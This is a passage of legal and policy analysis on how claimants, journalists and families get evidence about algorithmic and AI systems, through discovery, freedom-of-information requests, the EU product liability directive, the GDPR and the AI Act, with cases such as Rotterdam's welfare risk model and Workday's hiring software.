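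The 90% error rate that news reports and some researchers attribute to nH Predict is an allegation by the families, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). It is based on their complaint's claim that more than 90% of the denials patients challenged were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800.

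The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower than 90%. It could still be high, because many patients are too ill to appeal. A reversed denial also doesn't show that the prediction was wrong, since staff may have misused a reasonable estimate or the patient may have supplied new records. Michigan's 93% is much stronger evidence because reviewers checked thousands of findings, whether or not the person had complained.

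An expert could measure the tool's accuracy by comparing its predictions with how long patients needed care, but this would require some of the data Elkins refused. The families may not need to measure accuracy to prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise. The best evidence of that is how often staff departed from the prediction, how long they spent on each case and what happened to those who disagreed with it. A high rate of agreement would not be enough alone, because staff may also agree with a tool that is usually right.

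### Applicants' records on Workday's servers

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says Workday's screening software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday compares its tool to a spreadsheet or email system that carries out employers' instructions. In July 2024 the federal court in Northern California let his discrimination claims proceed, partly because the speed of the rejections suggested no person had been involved. In May 2025 the court also let other older applicants join his age-discrimination claim.

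Workday has had more success in discovery. Mobley asked for the data the company had used to check its Candidate Skills Match tool for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed, although its fact sheet described statistical tests for bias. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted the answer without further inquiry. That seems a mistake, because a company can test software for bias whether it calls it an algorithm or a model.

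Workday also withheld internal audits, arguing that they were protected because its lawyers had directed them. It said the underlying figures were protected too, because a lawyer had chosen which ones to include, and that it no longer had access to that dataset. The judge asked for more argument before deciding. Cen and colleagues' account, which runs to spring 2026, does not include a ruling on this.

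Workday agreed to produce training data for a related model that recognises skills. This could help explain how the software processes a résumé, but Mobley needs to know who applied, what score each person got and who advanced. Those records are on Workday's servers, but the company says they belong to the employers. Employers that received subpoenas have referred him back to Workday. An employer could resolve this by instructing Workday in writing to release its records, so a claimant in this position should ask the court to order both of them to cooperate together.

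## Freedom-of-information requests: Rotterdam's welfare model and the limits of public records

Derek Mobley may need a court order to learn how Workday's software scored him, but when a public body runs the software, anyone can ask for the records without suing. Journalists used this right to get a complete, working model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations.

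About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. Between 2017 and 2021 the city gave each of them a risk score and investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores each year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes one case in which officials went through a mother's laundry, counted toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. Lighthouse Reports, the non-profit newsroom that led the investigation, found that small errors had cost some people part or all of their benefits.

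### How the journalists got the model

Lighthouse Reports sent more than a hundred requests to public bodies in eight European countries. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) grades each kind of record by how hard it is to get.

| Record | Difficulty | What happened in Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy assessments, caseworkers' handbooks | Easy | The city released them |
| List of variables, performance tests, technical documents | Medium | The city released them |
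| Source code | Hard | The city released it after the first request |
| Trained model file | Hard | The city released it after a year-long dispute |
| Training data | Very hard | The city refused, then disclosed it by accident |

The source code showed how the city had trained the model, but nobody could calculate a score without the trained file. Rotterdam withheld the file under an exemption for records that would hinder its checks for offences, arguing that fraudsters could use it to game the system. In informal negotiations, the city at one point agreed to let the reporters run tests on an offline computer in its basement and take away only aggregate results, but it backed out.

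An independent committee heard the reporters' appeal in September 2022. Its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF, which suggests that such requests were new. Days later the city agreed to hand over the model file. The reporters believe they would never have got the file without the informal talks.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. When the reporters opened the code behind the charts, they found the records of the people in the dataset, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake and asked them to delete the data. The reporters moved it to a secure location, relied on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law, and decided to delete it only after publication.

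### How the model scored people

The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, the length of a person's last relationship and how often the person had emailed the city. Fifty-four of the variables were caseworkers' subjective assessments. The software turned any comment in one field into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

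Rotterdam's model combined 500 decision trees. Each tree used up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person to produce a number, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The software added up the numbers and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. Because each answer determined which question came next, the same trait could raise one person's score and lower another's.

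The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in the city's random checks, and the data did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. Only 52 of the people were under 27, although a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other variable, and younger people got higher scores.

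### What the tests found

The journalists called people high-risk if they scored in the top tenth, as the city did, and tested the model in two ways. In the first test, they compared the groups as they were. Men and women have equal treatment in this sense, called statistical parity, if

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man).

A gap could arise because the women in the data were younger, for example. So in the second test they made two copies of the dataset, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. The other characteristics, C, stayed the same, and parity then requires

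P(high risk | woman, C) = P(high risk | man, C).

| Comparison | How much likelier to be high-risk | Other traits held constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch rather than good Dutch | 2.2 times | Yes |
| Women rather than men | 1.25 times | Yes |
| Parents rather than people without children | A little over 2 times | No |
| People with financial problems rather than others | More than 2 times | No |
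| Migrant mothers rather than single Dutch men | More than 5 times | Yes |

Parenthood alone explained little of the gap between parents and others. Most of it came from traits that tend to go with having children.

WIRED shows how several modest effects can add up for one person. On a list of 30,000 people, where everyone above 27,000 risks investigation, a typical 30-year-old man ranks 16,815. Changing him to a woman adds 4,542 places, and giving her two children adds 2,134. A recent break-up after a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds another 1,959, which brings her to 28,717. These positions are estimates, because the journalists had to simulate the city's full list from the average and spread of its scores.

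The second test is good evidence of discrimination, since changing only a person's recorded gender changed the score, but it does not show that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. To check that, the journalists needed the result of each past investigation, which the city would not release. Some of the hypothetical people were also implausible, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

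In its own evaluation, the city found that the model was only 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the model was a poor basis for searching someone's home.

### Rotterdam's response

Rotterdam accepted the main findings, calling them "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable". It said its own tests had also found bias, that it had changed the selection of variables four times, and that it had suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. It had also concluded that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Also in 2021, a city alderman, Richard Moti, had said there was "no bias in both the input and output" of the algorithm.

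The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said Rotterdam had released the model partly to learn from outsiders. But the city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

### Amsterdam, where the city cooperated

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look. It used 15 variables and left out age, gender and nationality. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of it in June 2025. The city gave them documents, code and versions of the model. It also ran the journalists' tests on real data and returned only aggregate results. Rotterdam had offered a similar arrangement and then withdrawn it.

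This access let the journalists examine wrongful flags, which they could not do in Rotterdam. Early versions of the model had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training examples to correct this. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than people without Dutch nationality, and women more often than men. It also did no better than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

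Cooperation therefore produced better evidence than a year of conflict, with less risk to privacy. But Amsterdam was giving access to a project it had designed to be fair and had already ended. An agency that has ignored warnings about a system it still uses has much less reason to cooperate.

### Why such access is rare

Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted that gave them this much. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), the public did not have a full picture of how the model worked until six years after its first use.

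Freedom-of-information laws do not apply to private companies, so the outcome of a request depends largely on whether a public body holds the files. Rotterdam could release its model because it had taken over development from the consultancy Accenture in 2018 and had the files. Houston's school district never had the code that produced its teachers' scores, so it could not have released it. A public body that buys software should therefore require the supplier to hand over the documentation and test results, or it will have little to disclose.

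The requested record must also already exist. *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (2026), a digest of US rulings, includes a 2025 decision that a defence agency did not have to write a program to combine several databases into a new report. A requester can thus ask for bias tests an agency has already run but cannot make it run new ones. Requesting the model file and testing it independently may be more productive. Officials' use of chatbots leaves fewer records to request. In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn that agencies can shield decisions from oversight by not creating records of their AI use.

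A public body that has the record may still withhold it under an exemption. For these systems, the most common exemptions protect commercial secrets, law enforcement and personal data.

### Redacted crash reports in the United States

Carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance features to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to black out parts as confidential business information. In July 2026, Tesla's reported total reached a record 236 crashes. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, four were fatal, and the public had not connected any of them to Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving.

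*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covered the death of Phillip Eastman, a school board member, that October. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged in the car that killed him. The published entry was redacted, so his relatives could learn from a public file that software was involved, but not everything Tesla had told the government about it.

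The legal basis for such redactions is Exemption 4, which protects commercial secrets under federal law. The Supreme Court broadened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received in food stamps. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

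Under the foreseeable-harm rule, which Congress added in 2016, an agency can withhold an exempt record only if it also reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. The court in *Jigsaw Productions v. SEC* (2026) explained that the rule limits every exemption except Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute keeps secret. Judges have disagreed about whether the loss of confidentiality is enough harm under Exemption 4 or the company must stand to lose business.

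The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the hidden parts of the crash reports. Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled on three kinds of information:

- **Hardware and software versions.** The agency could withhold these because disclosure would cause competitive harm.
- **Descriptions of the crashes.** It could withhold these for the same reason.
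- **Operating conditions.** The judge could not conclude that the agency had shown harm from releasing data on the conditions for which Tesla had designed the feature.

The data on operating conditions would help families like the claimants in *Benavides*, who faulted Tesla for letting Autopilot run on unsuitable roads. The ruling on software versions is harder to accept as policy. Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to judge each version and count the crashes linked to it, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. That is plausible, but a car owner or safety researcher would need the same data to find out whether an update made the cars more dangerous. Exemption 4 does not let a judge weigh that public benefit against the harm to Tesla.

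Tesla has continued to request secrecy, asking the agency in March 2026 to keep marked information on eight reported crashes confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). A family that sues can still seek the same details in discovery, because an exemption from public release does not by itself block evidence in a lawsuit.

### The secret framework for testing AI models

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project requested the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis, then sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

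The two sides then reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had nonetheless declined to produce the key documents. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them:

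| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

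The government has a reasonable argument for withholding the partners' names, which came from companies' confidential customer lists. It is harder to believe that the government could not release a single sentence of the framework. Its claim under the cybersecurity statute covers 29 of the 30 records. If a court accepts that claim, the foreseeable-harm rule will not help the group.

The dispute could affect injured people too. If a model had passed a government review before it harmed someone, both sides in a lawsuit would want to know what the reviewers had tested.

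### Britain's welfare department

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, spent several years requesting records on the department's automated systems. In December 2024 The Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis from that February, which the charity had obtained. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. In summer 2024 the department had said publicly that the system raised no immediate concerns of discrimination.

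It blacked out which age groups and nationalities the system had wrongly selected more often, saying that fraudsters could exploit the details. It also stressed that a person always makes the final decision. That gives claimants some protection against losing a benefit unfairly, but it does not spare innocent claimants the delay and worry of an investigation.

The British Freedom of Information Act, unlike the American one, requires a public body that relies on the exemptions for law enforcement or commercial interests to show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. The Act also covers records that a contractor holds on the public body's behalf. Disclosure has mattered more since December 2025, when a new law allowed the department to have banks check accounts for signs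 that people are breaking benefit rules.

### The Florida State University chats

People can sometimes get a private company's data through a records request once the government has a copy. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. OpenAI says it identified a ChatGPT account it believed belonged to the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, and shared the information with police. Prosecutors listed more than 270 ChatGPT exhibits in a July 2025 filing, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*.

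WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) explains that the station got thousands of chats through a public records request to the state attorney's office. The same office provided more than 13,000 messages to the Florida Phoenix, whose article appeared in Orlando Weekly. Florida normally exempts records of active criminal investigations from disclosure, but the exemption generally does not cover documents that prosecutors have to give the defendant. This probably explains how reporters got the chats before the trial.

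The public could therefore read these conversations without a leak or a judge's unsealing order, which is how the Tumbler Ridge chats came out. Lawyers preparing a suit for the family of one victim, Robert Morales, could read them before filing. But the logs also contained sexual material about a fellow student and about a girl Ikner had described as 15. Neither had chosen to confide in ChatGPT, and they may not have known the messages existed.

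As in the Tumbler Ridge cases, the logs don't show what OpenAI knew before the FSU shooting. In a motion to dismiss one of the resulting lawsuits, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Florida prosecutors had subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats and reporting crimes.

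### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Dutch officials have long argued that disclosing a risk model would help people evade it. When campaigners asked for the risk model in SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, the ministry replied that lawbreakers would know which stored data to concentrate on, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*. The argument makes sense for a rule such as "check every claim above €2,000", because a cheat can claim €1,999 to avoid the check.

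The argument that disclosure would help people game the system is much weaker for Rotterdam's model. Recipients cannot change their age to lower their score, and they do not write their caseworkers' assessments. The reporters called the argument "completely baseless" for the systems they investigated, which goes slightly too far, because someone with an undeclared flatmate might hide him more carefully after learning that flatmates raise the score.

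The possible loss was also small. If random checks find a broken rule in 21% of cases and the model does 50% better, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 cases with the model and 210 without it. Even if recipients had learned to defeat the model completely, the city could have gone back to random checks and lost about 105 findings a year, some of them honest mistakes.

Rotterdam's disclosure can't show whether people would game a published model, because the city had stopped using the model before it released the file. A better test would be the *fraudescorekaart*, a scoring spreadsheet that Dutch municipalities used to choose welfare recipients for extra checks. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* explains that the organisation obtained the spreadsheet through records requests and published a version that lets anyone enter their details and see a score. Municipalities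 could measure any gaming by comparing the results of random checks before and after publication, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

Agencies could also release a model only after they replace it. This would not remove the risk entirely, since 70% of the variables in Rotterdam's 2017–2018 model were still in the 2020–2021 version. Delaying release would be a reasonable compromise for exact thresholds, but not for fairness results. Knowing that a system wrongly flags older people or foreign nationals gives a cheat almost nothing to change, but the people it flags could use that information to challenge their selection.

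Privacy is a better reason for withholding records. Rotterdam tried to protect the training data but mistakenly released intimate details of more than 12,000 people. Even without names, a neighbour might recognise someone from their family, language, district and time at the same address. The model file contained no such list, and the journalists could have run their main experiment without the leaked data. An agency can therefore have good reason to withhold the training data and still release the model.

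## European and British rights to evidence

Freedom-of-information laws rarely cover private companies, and most courts in continental Europe have nothing like American discovery. Claimants there have traditionally had to prove their case largely from evidence they already had. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes this for people injured by a product, including software. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so.

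The directive replaces a 1985 law and keeps its central rule that a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", in May 2026, but some guides still repeat it.

### Which products and which harms

Software can count as a product whether or not the company charges for it, so a free chatbot qualifies. Cloud services qualify too. The main exception is open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business.

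A chatbot company could still argue that the harm came from information, which is not a product according to the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a similar view of the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is different because the software composes each answer, and its developer decides how it should respond when a user mentions, say, a medicine. Claimants seem to have the better argument, but courts have not yet settled the question under the new directive.

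The directive covers these kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves, so the directive would not have helped the people Michigan falsely accused of fraud, or Derek Mobley. A user who developed a diagnosed psychosis after months of flattery from a chatbot could bring a claim.

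The start date will cause disputes because most large chatbots were on the market before December 2026. The recitals treat a substantial modification through a software update as a new release, so a company that replaces its model may bring its chatbot under the new rules. Both sides would then need records of which version was running and how much it differed from the previous one.

### Where it is law

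Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that as of late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve more had drafts. It found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). As of 4 December, Austria had only a ministry draft.

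If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a claimant there generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for the delay, but neither is much help to someone who needs a company's logs soon.

### From a plausible claim to a disclosure order

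An invented case shows how Article 9, on disclosure, would work. A German company launches a health chatbot in February 2027. Martin Keller, aged 61, takes a blood thinner and mentions it in his first message. Three weeks later, in the same conversation, he asks what to take for back pain. The chatbot recommends a common painkiller that makes serious bleeding more likely when taken with his medicine. He takes the painkiller for ten days and dies of a stomach haemorrhage. His widow and daughter have screenshots of the chatbot's last answer, a pharmacy receipt and the hospital's report.

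The family must sue first, because Article 9 applies only once a claim is before a court. They must then present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The screenshots, receipt and medical report should be enough, but the screenshots alone probably would not be, because they do not connect the chatbot's answer to the death. The family does not have to explain why the answer did not account for the blood thinner, since that is what they are trying to find out.

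Next, the family asks the company for the relevant evidence at its disposal: the full log with the model version, the company's tests on drug interactions, complaints about similar answers, recent change records, the weights and all the training data.

The judge may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider the interests of both sides and of third parties. A sensible order would cover the log, tests, change records and complaints, without the names of other users. It would exclude the weights and training data for now, because the other records may be enough to answer the question.

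The company says its test questions are a trade secret. Under Article 9, that claim is a reason for care but does not by itself defeat the request. The judge can let only a few named people see the documents, close part of a hearing or require a redacted version, and these limits can continue after the case ends.

The judge can also make the company present the material in an easily accessible and understandable form. Reed Smith notes that the company may have to compile or classify evidence as well as hand over existing documents. A rule like this would have helped in Michigan, where the unemployment agency proposed printing database records screen by screen.

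The company can also request evidence if it shows that it needs that evidence to answer the claim. Keller's medical history is an obvious example, and the family should expect to disclose it. But the same test of necessity should protect them from demands like the one for the Raine family's memorial records.

### When the court presumes a defect or a cause

Claimants must still prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. Article 10 lets the court presume the defect and the causal link in certain situations.

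| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically fits the defect | A causal link |
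| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

If the company produces the log but withholds its tests, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. The family does not have to prove that the company meant to hide anything, whereas US courts generally require proof of intent before they allow an adverse inference from lost electronic records.

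To show that the defect caused the death, the family would rely on the presumption in the fourth row of the table, because bleeding is the typical result of combining these two drugs. The company might object that this presumption requires an "established" defect, and that the court only presumed one. The objection seems weak, because accepting it would remove much of the penalty for withholding evidence, but a court will have to rule on it.

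Suppose the company discloses everything. The log shows that the model's input included Keller's first message, but its response did not take the message into account. The same mistake appears in 9 of 400 long conversations in the company's tests, and neither side's expert can explain it. The last row of the table is meant for such a case. According to the recitals, claimants should give reasons why proof is excessively difficult, but they do not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works. The family must then show that a defect is likely, which the test results would help them do.

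This last presumption will make more difference in some countries than in others. German judges normally have to be personally convinced that a fact is true, so a standard of likelihood helps claimants a great deal. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities. Reed Smith also found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Since states may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows them to, that wording may not survive a legal challenge.

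The company can rebut any of the presumptions. It might show that Keller's stomach was bleeding before he asked about his back, or that the chatbot had warned him twice in messages missing from the screenshots. If it withheld its tests, it may have to produce some of them to show that the product was safe, and the judge should be wary if it discloses only the results that help it.

Even if the family proves a defect, the company has several defences. One is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though states may remove this defence, as Finland does. The company can't avoid liability by proving that a later update introduced the fault if it controlled that update.

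A case like *Raine* would be much harder than the Kellers'. The court could presume a defect if test records were missing, but suicide usually has several causes, and a judge may not accept it as the typical result of a badly designed chatbot. OpenAI's evidence that Adam's suicidal thoughts began years earlier would then be its rebuttal on causation.

### Deleted logs and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

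The directive does not require companies to keep records in case somebody sues. Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a chatbot company that erased Keller's log after 30 days could say it had nothing to disclose. Whether erasing the log counts as a failure to disclose is unclear. If it doesn't, the safest policy for a company that expects to be sued is to keep very little. Families should immediately ask the company in writing to preserve its records. They should also use any national procedure for securing evidence before a lawsuit, since the directive leaves those procedures in place.

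The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have gone further. A draft in the files of the Council of the European Union describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for damage caused by an AI system. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

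The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let people ask a court for evidence about a high-risk AI system before they sued, if the company had already refused to provide it. The court could also have ordered the company to preserve that evidence. If the company disobeyed either order in a damages case, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care the evidence was meant to prove. A further presumption would have linked the fault to what the AI system did.

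Fault-based claims can cover discrimination and financial loss where national law allows, so the proposal might have helped rejected job applicants and people who had lost benefits. Its disclosure rules would not have helped much with ordinary chatbots, which EU law does not usually classify as high-risk. The loss of the preservation order matters most, because the surviving disclosure rules help only if companies happen to have kept the relevant records.

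### Compensation without an explanation

A presumption can let the Kellers win their case without learning why the chatbot gave that answer, and the next family would have to start its case from the beginning. If the Kellers' claim is worth €200,000 and the withheld tests would support fifty similar claims, the company saves money by withholding the tests and losing this case. The directive does not itself provide for fines against a company that refuses to disclose evidence, although national law may.

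A presumption still serves many claimants well. They need money to pay for a funeral or care, or to replace lost income, and years of argument over logs would use up some of it. A presumption also protects people who can't afford an expert to read what the company hands over. It encourages disclosure as well, because a company with a sound product will want to use its records to rebut the presumption.

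But some families sue mainly to find out what happened, as Angulo and Neima Benavides did when they turned down a confidential settlement from Tesla. A presumption is also a poor way to improve safety, because engineers can't repair a fault that nobody has identified. Courts should therefore apply it only after other measures fail. Where national law allows, a judge could first order disclosure and fine a company that disobeys. States must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, so the public will see some of the outcomes, but those judgments may contain little about the evidence if the company never produced it.

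### Industry's objections

Business groups opposed the disclosure rules in Germany. DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a submission by the national chambers of commerce, argued that the rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure. It warned that claimants could use them to fish for evidence, that companies would need elaborate documentation to protect themselves, and that the bill did too little to protect trade secrets.

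Critics are right that the change departs from German civil procedure, but the departure is deliberate. In German civil cases, each side is expected to bring its own evidence, which works for a car accident that both drivers saw but works badly when one side owns all the logs. According to the law firm CMS, many respondents to the EU's public consultation saw the burden of proof as an obstacle.

There is a real risk that claimants will request evidence just to search for a case, because nobody yet knows how much evidence they need to show that a claim is "plausible". If courts accept a bare allegation, companies will pay to settle weak cases. The requirement that the requested evidence be necessary should limit this, and a request for "all documents about safety" ought to fail even when the claim is strong.

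The Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's states, accepted that costs would rise but called the increase unavoidable and the directive largely sensible. The extra cost may be modest for software companies, since a careful developer already keeps test results and change records. It will be a heavier burden for a one-person business that sells an app. Judges can consider this when deciding what is proportionate, but the business may have to hire a lawyer to make the argument.

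DIHK's strongest argument concerns trade secrets. The directive requires states to give courts the power to protect them but leaves much of the detail to the states, and a judge who rarely handles software may not know which parts of a test report a competitor would want. This is a reason to improve court procedures, but not a good reason to refuse disclosure to a bereaved family, which has no competing product.

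### The right to an explanation: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Europeans can also get evidence through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. They can request it without suing or showing any loss. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much information this right covers.

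A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had judged her unable to pay. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and that saying more would reveal a trade secret. But the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

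A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least the following:

- the personal data behind each factor in her score
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's account. The list would have been a strong test of accuracy, but it would also have included data about other people.

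The Court of Justice required an explanation rather than a full technical record. The company must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a form that the person can understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner whose risk assessment contained a mistaken answer, wanted similar information.

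The ruling on secrecy may matter more. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person receives. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed-door examination. Austrian law had normally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that a state can't prescribe the outcome in advance. The company therefore no longer decides whether its own claim is valid. But CK, the claimant, has to rely on an official who may lack the time or skill to test the formula, and her own expert may never see it.

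The right applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, made it harder to avoid the right by adding a person at the final step. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

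Few chatbot conversations are decisions of this kind. A living user can still request a copy of the personal data the company holds about them, which should include the chats and arguably any safety flags on the account. The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, so the Kellers could make that request only if their country's law gave relatives the right.

### The AI Act: logs, incident reports and explanations

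The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems before and after they reach the market. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, welfare, credit and policing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

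| Rule | Who receives the information | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems record events automatically, and companies keep the logs for at least six months | Authorities, on request | 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died | National authorities | Formally 2 August 2026 |
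| An organisation that uses a high-risk system explains the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |

The two dates marked "formally" are misleading. *Article 113*, the Act's amended timetable, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026, and the postponement does not appear to cover the chapter that contains these rules. But both rules apply only to high-risk systems, and the articles that define that category take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a welfare recipient would do better to rely on the GDPR.

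Six months is also a short time to keep logs compared with the time a claimant has to sue. The liability directive allows three years from when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A company could therefore lawfully delete the evidence long before the filing deadline. An ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT is usually not high-risk, so the six-month rule does not apply to its conversations.

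Incident reports go to authorities, and the Act does not require anyone to send a copy to the victim or the family. A reason for this is that companies may report more openly if the report does not go straight to an opponent's lawyer. But the family may never learn that the company reported the death. In a lawsuit, the family should ask the company for its report and everything attached to it, because Article 9 of the liability directive has no exception for documents that a regulator has also seen.

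The Act has one useful rule on preserving evidence. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The liability directive adds an incentive to keep records. Its recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions, a breach that leads the court to presume a defect. From December 2027, a company that never built the required logging could therefore be worse off than one that built it and lost the data.

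### British coroners and a dead child's data

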